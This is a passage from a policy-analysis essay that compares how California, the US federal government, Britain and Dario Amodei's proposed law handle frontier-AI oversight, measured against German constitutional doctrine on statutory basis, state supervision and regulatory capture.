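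From January 2027, SB 53 requires the Office of Emergency Services to publish an anonymised annual report on incidents, and another department to recommend updates to the law's definitions. These requirements, which were in the statute from the start, resemble the duty to re-examine that the German court attached to its Kalkar decision.

Expertise may be harder to secure. After working on the study, one contributor joined Anthropic, another moved to the Office of Emergency Services, and an adviser joined OpenAI. These moves show that the state is recruiting from the same small group as the companies it has to check, though they do not discredit the study.

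### Washington's voluntary order and its export controls

President Trump signed an executive order on 2 June 2026 that invites developers to give the federal government early access to their most capable models. The government may examine a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to qualify. The NSA will use classified benchmarks (Ropes & Gray, 2026).

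The order expressly creates no licensing requirement, and Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) stress that it encourages but does not compel access. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* warned developers that taking part could still become an industry norm.

Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. It let them return on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's October 2026 analysis *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* concludes that the government had in practice created a licensing system. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about its testing framework.

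The White House has also sought promises from companies, six of which signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities in September. Duball describes it as a self-regulatory plan based on internal controls and independent audits in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomed the commitment in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* but thought it left other problems unsolved.

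On 3 December the companies and the White House task force agreed on deadlines. By 31 December the companies are to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors. By 31 January they are to adopt control standards and create independent committees to review their compliance. The deadline for hiring auditors therefore falls a month before the deadline for the standards they need. 凤凰网's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026) reports that nobody has yet fully defined the "key areas" the controls must monitor. The companies will hire the auditors themselves, as PIP did with TÜV Rheinland. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, could not identify any consequence for missing a deadline.

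### Does informal power fail where a weak statute passes?

German law allows informal arrangements. In 2002 the Federal Constitutional Court let the federal government negotiate directly with the operator of the Biblis A reactor, although the state of Hesse objected that supervising the plant was its job. But in decisions on public warnings that year, the court held that informal conduct that substitutes for a formal order needs the same legal basis as the order. A 30-day test would satisfy this rule if it were truly optional, but might violate it if a company did not dare refuse the "request".

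The forced withdrawal is a clearer case of interference. A German authority would have needed a statutory basis and would have had to give Anthropic the usual hearing and reasons. The Commerce Department did act under a statute, but Congress has exempted most export-control decisions from the usual rules on public comment and judicial review. Germany also gives its economics ministry broad powers over exports, but a German authority acts unlawfully if it uses a power for a purpose other than the one parliament intended. Under that rule, the lawfulness of the withdrawal would depend on whether the Commerce Department's real concern was foreign access or the general safety of the models.

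Secrecy makes this worse. Classifying test questions is easy to defend, but withholding the rules that decide whose model is delayed is much harder to justify. A company cannot prepare for a limit it does not know, and Congress cannot judge whether that limit is sensible.

By German standards, the federal arrangement fails tests that SB 53 passes. California's legislature enacted public rules that apply to every large developer, and a company can defend itself in court before it pays a penalty.

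But the federal government took frontier models off the market within days, which California has no power to do under SB 53. If the models were dangerous, that protected people better than a published report would have, and the German duty to protect is concerned with such results. However, informal power is as easy to withhold as to use. If the administration quietly lets a dangerous model through, perhaps because it favours the company, nobody outside can tell that it ever had a decision to make.

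### London's laboratory without powers

Britain has the kind of public laboratory that would count in its favour under German doctrine. Its AI Security Institute, founded in 2023, tests frontier models and employs specialists who can question a company's conclusions. In October 2026 the institute set out a plan to develop voluntary best practice for the industry.

A month later, members of Parliament from three parties explained why this may not be enough. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) praises the institute but points out that it is not a regulator. Companies can refuse to show it a new model or to tell it about an incident. If the institute thinks a model is dangerous and the company disagrees, the company can go ahead.

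The committee identified ten gaps. Britain has no statutory right of access to models, no independent verification of safety claims, and no power to halt a release. It also has not defined acceptable risk, which is the first decision German doctrine would give to parliament. Other gaps concern models used inside companies, protection for whistleblowers, and open-weight models, which anyone can download.

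The committee wants new legislation, including a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm. It says the government, accountable to Parliament, must decide what risk is acceptable. That is a little weaker than the essential-matters rule, which would require parliament to set the basic limits itself, even if a minister were accountable to it.

The committee can't bind the government, and even a statute would have limited reach because most of the leading developers are in the United States and China, beyond Britain's jurisdiction. A right to inspect models before their release in Britain would still give companies a reason to cooperate, but Britain has less leverage than the EU because its market is smaller.

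On 4 December, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Nvidia, Microsoft and others endorsed the Dumfries House Principles, which grew out of a meeting King Charles held in Scotland in September. The ten principles call for AI that is safe, honest and transparent by design, and for humans to keep responsibility for the most consequential decisions. They came out of confidential discussions, according to the Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026). The Straits Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026) reports that they are not meant to prescribe a regulatory system. The principles fill none of the committee's ten gaps. On Buck-Heeb's scale they are close to purely voluntary self-regulation, though the King encouraged them.

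### Amodei's outline for a law

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants Congress to go much further. In his November essay, he rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, but proposes legislation based on five principles.

Companies would have to assess the risks of every frontier model from the start of training or internal use, not just before sale. Government agencies, or private bodies they license, would test the models, and the government could block a release or a training run. *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (Parekh, 2026) explains that Amodei asks for a defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary and secretive decisions. Anthropic lacked that protection in June.

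Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with access like an employee's, much as bank examiners do. A company would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Parekh notes that Anthropic has adopted a similar wait, but of only 14 days. Finally, a qualified agency could hold back models that cross capability thresholds without matching safeguards.

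This outline comes closer to the doctrine than any American or British arrangement now in force. It would give the state information, a reserve power and supervised reviewers. Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter rules in most areas, and wants companies that obey the law to stay liable for negligence, whereas Ball's plan would protect certified companies from many lawsuits. The outline leaves unclear who decides how much risk is acceptable. If Congress merely told an agency to set thresholds, the German objection to delegating essential decisions would still apply, though less strongly because the agency would be public.

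| Demand | EU | California | Washington | London | Amodei's outline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **State can get the evidence** | Yes | Only company reports | If companies agree | If companies agree | Yes, including on internal models |
| **State can stop a model** | Yes, after release | No | Has done so through export controls | No | Yes, even during training |
| **Legislature sets acceptable risk** | No | Defines the harm only | No | No | Unclear |
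| **Public body adopts the safety rules** | The code, but not each framework | No | Secret benchmarks | No | An agency would apply thresholds |
| **Company gets a fair procedure** | Yes | Yes, in court | No published procedure | Not needed, as nothing is compulsory | Yes |
| **Public can object to a weaker safeguard** | No | No | No | No | Not addressed |
| **State supervises private reviewers** | It does not license them | No | Companies hire their own | The institute tests models itself | Yes, if it licenses them |

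### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, accused Amodei's plan of being regulatory capture, in which an industry bends regulation to its own benefit, according to AIAIAI.FYI (*Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits*, 2026). Critics of the industry had raised a related worry in September. Noah (*There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, 2026) called it foolish to reject regulation but did not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it. Karpf (*Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, 2026) pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it proposed to slow down.

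The charge has some force because compliance takes a larger share of a small firm's revenue. If tests and resident evaluators cost $20 million a year, a developer with revenue of $500 million would spend 4 per cent of its revenue on them, and one with $10 billion only 0.2 per cent. Companies can also write weak duties that look strict. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) examined a federal blueprint from OpenAI that would require a government evaluation before a model's release. Under the blueprint, the evaluator could not block the release, and the developer could go ahead if the evaluation missed a deadline.

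Amodei's version is harder to explain as simple self-interest. A waiting period would restrain the leading company first and give its rivals time to catch up. A company that wanted comfortable rules would also be unlikely to ask to keep its liability. In June, Anthropic still accepted in its *Policy on the AI Exponential* that a federal law might override state rules on the safety functions that law covered, so Amodei's November position gives up something the industry wants. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) strongly agrees with Amodei about state laws and liability, though he considers Anthropic's own safety standards woefully inadequate.

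German doctrine allows rule-makers to consider a proposal even if its author would profit from it. Manufacturers, for example, help write DIN standards. The test is whether a public body can reject or tighten the proposal after hearing people with other interests. Three advocacy groups sponsored SB 53, which is one reason it is hard to dismiss as the companies' own bill. Amodei's outline will have to go through Congress, where Democrats take control of both houses in January. Any bill they pass will still need the signature of a president whose adviser has already called the outline capture.
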